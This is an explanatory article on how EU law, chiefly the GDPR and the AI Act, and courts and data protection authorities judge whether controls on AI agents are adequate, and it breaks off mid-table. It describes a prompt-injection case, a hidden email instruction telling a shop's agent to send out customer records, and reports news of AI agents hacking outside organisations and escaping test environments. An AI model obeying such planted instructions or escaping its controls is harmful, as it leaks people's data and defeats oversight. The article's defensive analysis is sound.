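# How regulators judge whether controls on AI agents are adequate

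## What does the law ask of an organisation that runs an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment systems, with little human involvement. An online furniture shop might use one to handle customer email. If a customer writes that a table has arrived with a cracked leg, the agent looks up the customer's record, checks the delivery date against the returns policy, books a collection and sends a reply. The agent chooses these steps itself, and staff don't normally read the reply before it goes out.

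European Union law requires the shop to keep this agent under control but does not list the required controls. The shop must take "appropriate" measures, and an authority may decide afterwards, often because something has gone wrong, whether they were appropriate. Two laws matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle information about people, and authorities have applied it since 2018. The AI Act governs AI systems as products, and its main duties for risky uses do not start until December 2027.

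### What an agent can do, and what can stop it

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They treat tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, which only produces text. A shop's chatbot might misinform a customer about the returns policy, but an agent can also book a van, pay out a refund or send somebody's address to a stranger.

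It can do the last of these without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Suppose a stranger emails the shop asking about sofas and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send the fifty most recent customer records to an outside address. The model receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, so it may act on the hidden line. This is called prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it so that the system takes it for an instruction.

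Controls are everything that limits, watches or can undo what an agent does, including the procedures and people around it. Against the sofa mail, permissions probably give the most protection. If the agent can open only the record of the person writing, it cannot send fifty records. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. An approval rule would hold any message with an attachment until an employee has looked at it. Isolation would confine the agent to a closed environment with access to only a short list of outside services. Logs let the shop find out later which records left. Monitoring may raise an alarm at the third record instead of the fiftieth, but someone must then be available to stop the agent and have a stop function to do so. Undoing the damage is harder, because the shop can cancel a collection but cannot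 recall an email. That is a reason to require approval before the agent sends certain emails but not before it books a van.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) enforces the GDPR there and can impose fines under it. Its guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), includes measures of all these kinds, including hard limits on the number of steps an agent may take. The list starts with the advice to accept the possibility of failure.

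### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies whenever an organisation handles personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. A mailbox agent handles personal data when it reads names, addresses and orders, and sometimes mentions of an illness or a divorce. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of "processing", the GDPR's word for any handling of personal data. One agent can serve several processing operations, and their risks may differ. For example, a complaint about an injury from a collapsing chair needs different care from a question about a delivery slot, even if the same software answers both.

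Four provisions contain the duty:

- Article 5(1)(f) makes security a basic principle. The organisation must protect personal data against unauthorised use and accidental loss through appropriate technical or organisational measures.
- Article 24 requires appropriate measures to ensure that the processing as a whole complies with the GDPR. The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it does.
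- Article 25 brings the duty forward to the design stage. It also requires that, by default, a system handles only the data each purpose needs, so an agent with standing access to the entire customer database starts badly.
- Article 32 requires a level of security appropriate to the risk. The organisation must take into account the cost, the context and the state of the art, meaning the level of protection that current, available and proven methods can give at the time of assessment.

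Article 32 gives some examples, including encryption and regular testing of the measures, but adopting them all does not guarantee compliance. "Appropriate technical and organisational measures" may include a software setting, a staff rota or a training course, and courts decide case by case whether the combination was enough.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although many of its duties start later. It has no legal category of "agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers agents to be covered by the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model. The rules for both therefore apply to agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Nannini and colleagues think the category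 was left out deliberately, because a definition based on what AI systems do doesn't need rewriting for every new architecture.

How much the Act requires depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out four groups. The Act prohibits some practices. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, logging, data quality and human oversight, which is the ability of a person to understand, supervise, override and stop a system while it is in use. Systems such as chatbots have transparency duties. All other systems face no requirements. An estimate from the time of the Commission's 2021 proposal put this last group at 85% of AI systems, but agents were not yet in wide use, so the figure is weak evidence about them. However, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, reach a compatible view from the text of the Act: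 most agents count as AI systems, but most of the substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and agents are not necessarily high-risk.

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The furniture shop's agent is in neither group, so the Act requires little beyond making sure customers are able to find out that they are dealing with an AI system.

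The shop then starts to sell on instalments and lets the agent decide from a customer's record who may pay later. Nannini and colleagues class a customer-service agent as high-risk once it forms part of credit or insurance decisions, so the shop's agent may become high-risk without any change to its software. In their account, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design.

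### Who carries which duty

The GDPR and the AI Act both assign duties by role, but their roles do not match. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses the system in its work.

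Suppose the shop rents its agent from a software company, which runs it on its own servers. The shop is the controller because it decided to have software answer its customers, and it is also the deployer because it uses the agent in its business. The software company is the processor of the mail and the provider of the agent. A third firm supplies the language model, and the AI Act puts separate duties on it as the provider of a general-purpose model. If the customers' mail passes through that firm's servers, it will normally be a processor too.

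These roles depend on what each company does, so they can change. If the software company keeps the shop's mail for its own purposes, such as training its next product, it becomes a controller for that use. If the shop builds an agent on a bought-in model and puts it to work under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The shop can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the shop may have done so when it let a mail agent decide on credit. The software company may well use its agent on its own support mailbox too. It would then hold all four roles, as provider and deployer of the agent, controller of its own customers' data and processor of the shop's.

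The allocation of roles determines who is responsible for a missing control. Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR bind the controller, while Article 32 binds both controller and processor. A shop that rents its agent therefore remains responsible for measures it did not build and may be unable to inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this worse by widening the existing knowledge gaps between the firm that makes the model, the firm that makes the system and the firm that uses it.

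### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, a date that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets beside the new ones. The EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the amendment into account, and these are the dates in it that matter most for agents:

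| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the prohibitions and of the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

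The European Commission gives general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date generally come under the Act only if someone significantly modifies them.

That amendment did not change the GDPR, but a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as planned.

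The Council's version would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify when data count as pseudonymised. The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), also lists easier handling of excessive requests, exemptions for research, permission to use sensitive data in AI systems under safeguards, and new arrangements for reporting incidents. Neither White nor The Brussels Times describes a change to the duty to take appropriate measures. For now, the four articles are unchanged.

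### Why data protection is the place to look

The AI Act uses open wording similar to the GDPR's, and in one place it uses the same phrase. Deployers of high-risk systems must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions for use. What such a phrase requires in practice depends mostly on cases. The GDPR has years of cases in which an authority or a court judged whether a particular access rule, or the lack of a log, was acceptable.

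As of early December 2026, there is no known fine or decision under the AI Act on whether controls are adequate. There could hardly be one for high-risk systems, because the duties do not apply yet. Authorities have begun to use the powers they do have. Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has finished its first inspections, but these concerned prohibited practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

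In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has since asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their security and safety practices in response. Any decision could be the first under the Act on whether controls on agents were adequate. But it would concern the developers of the most advanced models, and might be of little help to a furniture shop that uses an agent to handle its mailbox.

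The GDPR's record applies directly to that mailbox. The agent handles personal data, so a data protection authority can already examine its permissions and logs under Article 32, whether or not the AI Act ever classes the agent as high-risk. For the AI Act, the same record is only an analogy. The market surveillance authorities that will check AI systems against that Act come from product safety, and they will have to consider harms that don't involve personal data. They may interpret "appropriate" as data protection authorities have, but no rule requires them to.

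## How do courts decide whether a measure was appropriate?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on what the GDPR means, but national courts decide the disputes themselves. A national court that is unsure about a point of EU law sends questions to the CJEU and then uses the answers to decide the case. Other national courts must follow those answers if a similar issue comes before them, according to a press release on the leading case about security, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023).

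The CJEU's judgment in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (14 December 2023) contains the test that courts must use for "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The case arose from a claim for about €510.

### The attack on the Bulgarian tax agency

On 15 July 2019 the media reported that someone had broken into the IT system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from it were on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One of them, called VB in the judgment, sought 1,000 leva for her fear that someone might misuse her data in future, or blackmail, assault or even kidnap her.

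The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all the necessary measures before the attack. It also argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by people who did not work for it. An administrative court in Sofia dismissed VB's claim in 2020, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She probably would have struggled to prove this, because the agency held most of the evidence. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

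### What a breach proves

The CJEU has held that unauthorised access to personal data does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate. It relied mainly on the wording of the GDPR. Article 32 requires a level of security appropriate to the risk, which implies managing risks rather than eliminating them, and the preamble likewise refers to mitigating risks. The court also reasoned that the controller's duty to demonstrate compliance would make no sense if the controller had to prevent every breach, because any breach would then prove non-compliance, whatever evidence the controller offered.

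A breach can count as evidence that a controller's measures were inadequate, but the CJEU has held that the controller must have a chance to rebut that conclusion. In MediaMarktSaturn (C-687/21), decided on 25 January 2024, staff at a Saturn store mistakenly gave a customer's appliance and papers to another customer who had jumped the queue. The papers listed the first customer's employer, income and bank details, and an employee got everything back within half an hour. The CJEU held that such a mistake can indicate inadequate measures, because it may result from negligence or from a failure to consider the organisation's risks. However, a court must also consider all the evidence the controller offers in its defence.

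Copyright law now has a similar rule. On 9 July 2026 the CJEU ruled on a website with a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's diary, which is still under copyright in some member states. PPC Land reports that the court found state-of-the-art geo-blocking can be enough, even though determined users can get around it with a virtual private network. Although the judgment does not interpret the GDPR, it suggests that the CJEU also tolerates imperfect safeguards outside data protection.

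### The two stages

Under paragraph 42 of the Bulgarian judgment, a court first identifies the risks of a breach that the processing creates and their possible consequences for people, considering how likely and severe each risk is. It then assesses whether the measures fit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

In the first stage, a court would consider that any stranger can write to the furniture shop's mailbox agent, so an email with a hidden instruction is fairly likely to arrive at some point. The harm it could do depends on what the agent can open and send, which might be a single delivery address or the whole customer database, including letters about injuries. The court can decide whether the shop needed an approval rule only after it has assessed this likelihood and harm. Letting the agent reply unsupervised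 may be acceptable if it can open only the sender's record, but unacceptable if it can open every customer's.

Courts consider cost only at the second stage. The shop may argue that a safeguard was too expensive for the protection it offered, but the safeguard's price does not affect how large the risk was.

The Bulgarian court also asked how closely it should review the measures. The CJEU left controllers some discretion in choosing them, but it did not tell courts to defer to that choice. A court must look beyond how the controller intended to comply and examine what the measures consisted of, how the controller applied them, and what effect they had in practice. Suppose the shop's written policy requires an employee to check every outgoing attachment. If the shop never switched the check on, the policy counts for little. If the check is on but one employee approves four hundred messages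 an hour, the shop has applied its policy and still has almost no protection.

In *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system*, Porcedda (2024) criticises the decision to leave this assessment to national courts. There is no catalogue of state-of-the-art measures, so courts that judge case by case may develop the law in different directions. Porcedda would prefer member states to coordinate the technical evaluation at EU level, with authorities that have cybersecurity expertise. The criticism seems fair, because the CJEU did not say whether the tax agency's measures were adequate. The two-stage method is settled, but a Bulgarian and a Spanish court could apply it to the same agent and disagree, so the outcome is often hard to predict.

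### The controller has to prove it

VB had lost in Sofia because she could not prove the agency's failure. The CJEU instead placed the burden of proof on the agency. It read Articles 5(2), 24 and 32 together as requiring the controller to prove that it processes personal data with appropriate security, and called this "a rule of general application" that also covers claims for damages. It also reasoned that the burden encourages controllers to do everything in their power to prevent unlawful processing, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove what happened inside someone else's IT system.

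In a damages claim, the leak does not prove that the shop's measures were inadequate, but if the shop cannot produce evidence that they were adequate, it will probably lose on that issue. It would need to show what it knew about the risks, which permissions the agent had on the day of the leak, and whether anyone had tested the limits on the agent. Much of this evidence is impossible to recreate afterwards, especially if the shop or its supplier has since changed the agent's settings or model.

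An expert report can help, but the CJEU refused to make it decisive. The GDPR has no rules on evidence, so national rules apply, provided they do not make claims excessively difficult. A rule that always required a report would risk doing that. Other evidence, such as a recent review of the measures by an independent authority, sometimes makes a report unnecessary. The review has to be recent because Article 24 requires controllers to update their measures where necessary. When there is a favourable report, the court must still make its own assessment and may not conclude automatically that the measures were appropriate. A court would be unlikely to give more deference to a security audit paid for by the agent's supplier. Similarly, the GDPR treats approved codes of conduct and certification as one element by which a controller may demonstrate compliance.

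Even when the controller fails to prove its case, the claimant can recover damages only if they suffered harm and the infringement caused it. The CJEU accepted that fear of future misuse can count as harm and that the harm doesn't have to reach any level of seriousness, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances.

The CJEU ruled on damages again on 19 March 2026, in Brillen Rottler (C-526/24). According to the law firm E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*, the court held that a breach of the right of access, which lets people see the data an organisation holds on them, can itself be grounds for a damages claim. *CJEU on the GDPR*, by the law firm CMS, stresses that the claimant still needs a causal link between the breach and the damage. The case did not concern security, and no known judgment of 2026 has changed the two-stage test.

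### Blaming an attacker or an employee

The tax agency's other defence was that criminals had done the damage. Article 82(3) frees a controller from paying damages only if it can show that it bears no responsibility for what caused the harm. The CJEU held that an outside attack does not excuse a controller that made the attack possible by neglecting its duties. The controller can still avoid liability by proving that its failure did not cause the harm. For instance, a shop that had kept no logs might argue that logs would not have stopped a single email from leaving, but if it had given the agent access to the whole database, it could not argue that tighter permissions would have made no difference.

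The stranger who hides an instruction in an email is also an outsider, so the same reasoning should apply to prompt injection. If anything, the shop's position is weaker than the tax agency's, because the shop's own software sent the data out.

A company also cannot avoid liability just by showing that an employee disobeyed its instructions. In the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a lawyer had told the operator of a legal database to stop using his data for advertising, but it kept sending him leaflets, even after he complained. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have failed to follow instructions. The CJEU held that the controller must ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. To avoid liability, the company would have to prove that no breach of its own duties caused the damage.

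The case was about advertising, although the CJEU relied partly on Article 32(4), which requires controllers to make sure that natural persons under their authority process data only on instructions. An AI agent is not a natural person, but if a company cannot avoid liability by pointing to an employee who ignored a clear instruction, it would be odd if it could do so by pointing to software that failed to follow one. An instruction telling the agent never to disclose customer records would therefore be weak evidence that the shop had taken an appropriate measure, unless the shop could also show that something enforced the instruction.

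### When removal within an hour is too late

On 1 August 2018 an unknown person posted a false advertisement on the Romanian online marketplace publi24.ro, presenting a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. She sued, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as Case C-492/23.

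The CJEU was unusually specific about the measures the operator must take. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator is a controller of the personal data in users' advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about somebody's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures to try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements unlawfully.

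*The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) points out that the operator is not strictly liable for every later copy and must have the chance to show that its security measures were appropriate. That matches the Bulgarian case. Korpisaari also warns against reading the judgment as a duty to monitor everything users post, because the ruling depended so much on the sensitive data, the obvious harm and the advertiser's anonymity. The CJEU did not explain how much identity checking, screening or protection against copying would be enough.

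Subject to those limits, Russmedia is probably the most important judgment for agents that can send or publish things. The operator reacted quickly, but that did not undo the harm. Where a leak is irreversible and the data are sensitive, a court may expect a control that works before the action and treat a fast response as a supplement. For the shop, holding back an email that mentions a customer's illness would then be a better control than promising to investigate complaints the same day.

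### What an authority needs before it can fine

The cases so far concern compensation, which only makes good the harm. Data protection authorities impose fines under Article 83. The CJEU describes the purpose of these fines as essentially punitive, so the conditions for imposing them differ from those for awarding compensation.

The main judgment is the CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). Deutsche Wohnen, a property group, kept tenants' payslips, tax data and other documents in an electronic archive with no way to delete them. The Berlin data protection authority objected in 2017 and fined the company about €14.4 million in 2019. One of the questions was whether the authority had to show fault or whether the infringement alone was enough.

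The CJEU held that an authority may fine a controller only if it establishes that the controller infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently, and that member states may not drop this condition. The court set a fairly low threshold. It is enough that the controller "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it actually knew. The authority doesn't have to identify a guilty individual or show that management knew about the infringement. A company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf.

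A court can infer fault from an earlier warning, as a Danish High Court judgment shows. A region's database had let users open other people's health records by altering a web address. According to Littler, the court found a breach of Article 32 because the region should have known about the weakness, particularly after a breach of the same type in 2018. An organisation whose agent has already followed a hidden instruction would similarly be expected to know that it could happen again. Because prompt injection is widely known, the organisation may be expected to know about the risk even before the first incident.

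After the Deutsche Wohnen case returned to Berlin, Regional Court I confirmed an infringement on 9 June 2026 but cut the fine to €900,000. Both sides presented this as a success. The Berlin data protection authority (BlnBDI), in *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), emphasised the finding that the company could reasonably and technically have protected former tenants' data better and deleted the data in time. The company's lawyers, in Latham & Watkins' *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026), emphasised that it had spent over €4 million on a new system by May 2018 and that no outsider had gained access to the data. They also acknowledged that the court thought the company could have finished the project earlier.

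*Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (Lauwereys, 2026), an independent report, attributes the reduction to the company's cooperation and its work on a technical solution. So these efforts lowered the fine but did not excuse the infringement. The judgment concerned deletion and data protection by design under Article 25, which, like Article 32, uses the phrase "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The judgment was not yet final in June, and both sides could appeal, according to MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026).

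### Does the burden of proof carry over to fines?

"Appropriate" should mean the same thing in regulatory enforcement as in compensation claims. The CJEU derived its two-stage test from Article 32 itself, and it interprets such provisions uniformly throughout the EU. An authority that applied a different test would risk losing in court. But the rules on proof and fault come partly from Article 82, which covers only compensation.

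| | Damages claim | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Is a breach enough to show inadequate measures? | No | No |
| How does the decision-maker assess the measures? | In two stages, by risk and then by fit | In the same two stages |
| Who must prove that security was appropriate? | The controller | Probably the controller, though the CJEU has not ruled on this directly |
| Who must prove fault? | Nobody: the law presumes it unless the controller disproves responsibility | The authority |
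| Must someone have suffered damage? | Yes | No |
| Does the gravity of the infringement change the amount? | No | Yes |

Only the third row is uncertain. One argument for carrying the burden of proof over to fines is that the CJEU called it a general rule that must "also" apply to damages, so it cannot apply only to damages. Another is that in *Deutsche Wohnen* the CJEU based the power to fine on the controller's responsibility, which includes being able to demonstrate that its measures are effective.

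However, the formal ruling in the Bulgarian case mentions only actions for damages. One of the reasons behind the ruling also has less force when applied to an authority, which, unlike VB, has extensive powers to investigate. The CJEU also noted that authorities must respect due process when they use their powers, which matters more when the result is a punishment.

On the most plausible reading, a controller that cannot produce evidence of appropriate security will probably be found to have infringed the GDPR, but the authority must still establish intent or negligence. It cannot simply presume fault the way a court would in a damages claim. In practice, this requirement may make little difference. If the shop gave its agent access to every customer record and never assessed what could go wrong, the missing assessment is itself a sign of negligence. The requirement matters more for a shop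 that assessed the risk and chose sensible controls but lost the paperwork.

The fault requirement in *Deutsche Wohnen* also applies only to fines. An authority has other powers, including reprimands, orders to bring processing into line with the GDPR, and temporary or permanent bans. For a business that depends on its agent, an order to switch it off could cost more than a fine.

### When an authority may leave it at that

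An authority that finds an infringement doesn't always have to punish it. The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) reproduces a ruling about a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank reported this to the data protection authority of Hesse and disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The authority took no corrective measure. The customer, who had found out by accident, sued to make the authority act, arguing that it should have fined the bank.

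The CJEU held that an authority must act where a corrective measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy the problem. In exceptional cases it may refrain, for example when the controller had appropriate measures in place in principle and, as soon as it learned of the breach, did what was needed to end it and prevent a repetition. Monitoring and a working stop function for an agent are therefore useful even when they come too late to prevent a leak, but only if the other measures were already sound. The person affected has no right to demand a fine, but can ask a court to review in full how the authority handled the complaint.

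The customer had also complained that the bank's employees had wide access to customer data and that it kept access logs for only three months. The Hesse authority asked for longer retention. It accepted the wide access in principle, provided each user knew the conditions for looking at data, and saw no need for a systematic review of every type of access. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether the authority had handled the complaint with due diligence. Relying on the authority's view of access would be risky for an AI agent, because an employee who knows the rules can understand the consequences of breaking them, whereas an agent with the same access may follow a hidden instruction in the material it reads.

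## What have data protection authorities punished as inadequate?

The CJEU has settled how to assess a measure but has rarely said which measures are enough. Data protection authorities have to be more specific, because they examine one organisation's passwords, permissions and logs and must explain what was missing.

### A digest of European decisions

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities cooperate, commissioned an overview of these decisions from an outside expert, Professor Eleni Kosta. Her *One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing and Data Breach Notification* (EDPB, 2024) covers cases of hacking, ransomware and accidental disclosure. The EDPB published it on 18 January 2024 and presented it as a resource for the authorities' case handlers, who can look up which measures their colleagues did and did not find appropriate.

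For the EDPB's digest (2023), Kosta searched the Board's public register between 10 July and 31 August 2023. A search for Article 32 returned 62 decisions, one for the duty to report a breach to the authority returned 54, and one for the duty to tell the people affected returned 38. The law firm Harneys puts the total at 90 in *Insights from EDPB's One-Stop-Shop case digest on Security of Processing* (2024), so many decisions must have appeared in more than one search. Kosta then selected the most significant decisions.

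The digest is a useful introduction to the older cases, but it can't show how often authorities find security inadequate, because Kosta chose decisions for their importance. It covers only the "one-stop-shop", the procedure in which one authority takes the lead on companies that process data in several member states. It therefore leaves out purely domestic cases, which excludes most hospitals and public bodies. It contains nothing later than August 2023, and its views are not necessarily the Board's, so an organisation could not rely on it as an official interpretation.

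### Capita's unanswered alert

One of the most detailed recent decisions comes from the United Kingdom. The UK kept the text of the GDPR when it left the EU, and its version of Article 32 requires the same "appropriate technical and organisational measures". British decisions therefore apply a closely related law to the same kinds of failure, though they are not precedents in the EU.

*Penalty Notice* (2025), issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, describes a breach at Capita, an outsourcing company whose services include pension administration. On 22 March 2023 a Capita employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Detection software raised an alert of the second-highest priority within ten minutes. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours to disconnect the infected device from the network.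 The intruder needed less than five hours to take over an administrator account, and used it to reach at least eight sections of the network. By 31 March the intruder had copied data about 6,656,037 people and tried to install ransomware on more than a thousand machines.

The ICO found that Capita had both responded too slowly and done too little to stop an intruder from moving from an ordinary device to an administrator account and on to the rest of the network. Capita lacked two controls that apply least privilege. It had not divided its administrator accounts into tiers, which would have kept a stolen password for one layer of the network from working in a more sensitive one, and it had no system for granting administrator rights only for a limited time and a stated reason.

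Penetration testers, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses, had warned Capita about the problem with administrator accounts in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. Capita fixed one of these findings on 22 March, the day the attack began, and had not yet fixed another. It ran 139 penetration tests in about a year, but could not show that it had ever tested the systems the data came from. When deciding which systems to test, it had not considered how sensitive their data was.

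Capita eventually admitted that its measures had been inadequate, but it disputed many of the details. It argued that it could not analyse all its test reports together because its business units operated separately. The ICO replied that Capita's own rules required every unit to send its reports to a central security office, which therefore knew or should have known about the weakness. The ICO also thought the company's size made it more important to share such findings.

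Capita argued that its one-hour target for responding to the alert was an internal ambition, not a legal duty, and that the ICO had exceeded its powers by relying on it. The ICO answered that it has to examine an organisation's internal measures and whether the organisation follows them. It also compared the target with those of 16 commercial monitoring services, which promised responses within 15 minutes to four hours, averaging just over one hour. Capita's target was therefore normal for the industry.

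Capita also blamed an unusual number of alerts. High-priority alerts had doubled that March, but Capita had answered fewer than 30% of such alerts on time in every month since November 2022, and its record was even worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. It had one analyst on each shift. Finally, Capita said its software had automatically stopped the suspicious process. Only a person could isolate the device, however, and the ICO noted that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned the automatic stop and that the process had run long enough to download the attacker's tools.

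The ICO fined Capita plc £8 million as a controller and fined its pensions subsidiary, which handled data for over 600 pension schemes, £6 million as a processor. It had first proposed a total of £45 million. ICO's *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists the mitigating factors Capita put forward, including its improvements after the attack and its support for the people affected. Capita settled and agreed not to appeal, so no court has reviewed the ICO's reasoning.

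The law blog Alston Privacy groups this case with the UK ICO's actions against the software supplier Advanced, the law firm DPP Law and the genetic testing company 23andMe, all for similar failings.

### France Travail and Free

France's data protection authority, CNIL, issued two major decisions on security within ten days of each other in January 2026. In both cases, the intruder got in through an access route meant for staff or partners.

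France Travail is France's national employment agency. In early 2024 hackers tricked their way into the accounts of advisers at Cap Emploi, a network of partner organisations that helps disabled people find and keep work. Through those accounts they reached data on everyone who had registered with the agency in the past 20 years, including national insurance numbers and addresses. They did not reach the complete files, which may include health data.

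In its statement on the €5 million fine, *Data breach* (2026), CNIL says that the advisers' login procedure was too weak, the logs were inadequate for detecting abnormal behaviour, and advisers could see data on people they were not supporting. Assured (2026) adds that passwords needed only eight characters, that the system allowed 50 failed login attempts where CNIL recommends ten, and that staff could log in without a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

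France Travail tried to blame Cap Emploi, according to Assured, but CNIL held the agency responsible for the technical failings. France Travail had identified most of the appropriate measures in its own impact assessments before the processing began, but had not put them in place. CNIL took this into account when it set the fine at half the €10 million maximum for a public body's security failure.

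France Travail (2026) accepted the decision but regretted its severity, pointing to its strong commitment to cybersecurity since the incident. Work done after an attack can't rebut a finding about what was missing before it, but it is relevant to the other part of the decision, which ordered the agency to show what it had corrected and when it would finish, or pay €5,000 for each day of delay.

In the second case, an attacker gained access in October 2024 to data on 24 million subscriber contracts at Free Mobile and Free, two French telecoms companies. The data included bank account numbers, and more than 2,500 people complained. CNIL fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million. In its statement, also headed *Data breach* (2026), CNIL criticised the login to the virtual private network (VPN) that employees used to work from home, and found that the companies' measures for detecting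 abnormal behaviour had not worked.

The €42 million also covered failings other than security. CNIL found that the companies had told customers too little about the breach, and that Free Mobile had kept former subscribers' data for too long. Mondaq's *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR* reports that Free Mobile still held data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier, including three million that had ended over ten years earlier. Deleting old data is also a security measure because it leaves an intruder less to take, although a different article of the GDPR requires it.

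The ICO tied the failure to the harm more closely than CNIL did. It found it more likely than not that nobody would have taken Capita's data if the company had answered the alert within an hour, or even within four. CNIL found only that the missing measures "could have made the attack more difficult". In the Free case, it stressed that nobody can eliminate every risk and that such measures are meant to make a breach less likely and less severe. A company before CNIL would therefore gain little by arguing that a determined attacker would have got in anyway.

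### Six failures that recur

The law firm Taylor Wessing reviewed CNIL's security sanctions of 2026 and found the same avoidable weaknesses at large companies and public bodies, as reported in LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité : la CNIL est passée à la vitesse supérieure*. Several shorter cases from 2026 help to test that impression:

- CNIL fined a private hospital, the Hôpital privé de la Loire, €500,000. According to Boero (2026), in *Un pirate a fouillé sans être repéré les dossiers médicaux*, the hospital required neither a VPN nor a second login factor, and an intruder spent five days in the records of 524,867 patients.
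- Italy's authority fined the telecoms company Wind Tre €1.7 million. EDPB's *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures* dates the decision to 14 May 2026.
- Sweden's authority fined Miljödata SEK 1.8 million. Intruders reached records on 2.2 million people and went unnoticed for three days, as Rijo (2026), in *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*, reports.
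- CNIL imposed ten fines in one campaign on cybersecurity in local government, which it announced in *Cybersécurité des collectivités territoriales*.
- CNIL's sanctions committee heard a case against the electronics retailer Boulanger on 22 October 2026. The group PURR attended and described the hearing in *La CNIL se penche sur Boulanger* (2026). The committee had not announced a decision by 8 November, so the findings are still allegations by the rapporteur, the official who presents the case for a sanction.

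The table shows which failures appear in which cases.

| Failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Known weakness left open | Capita |
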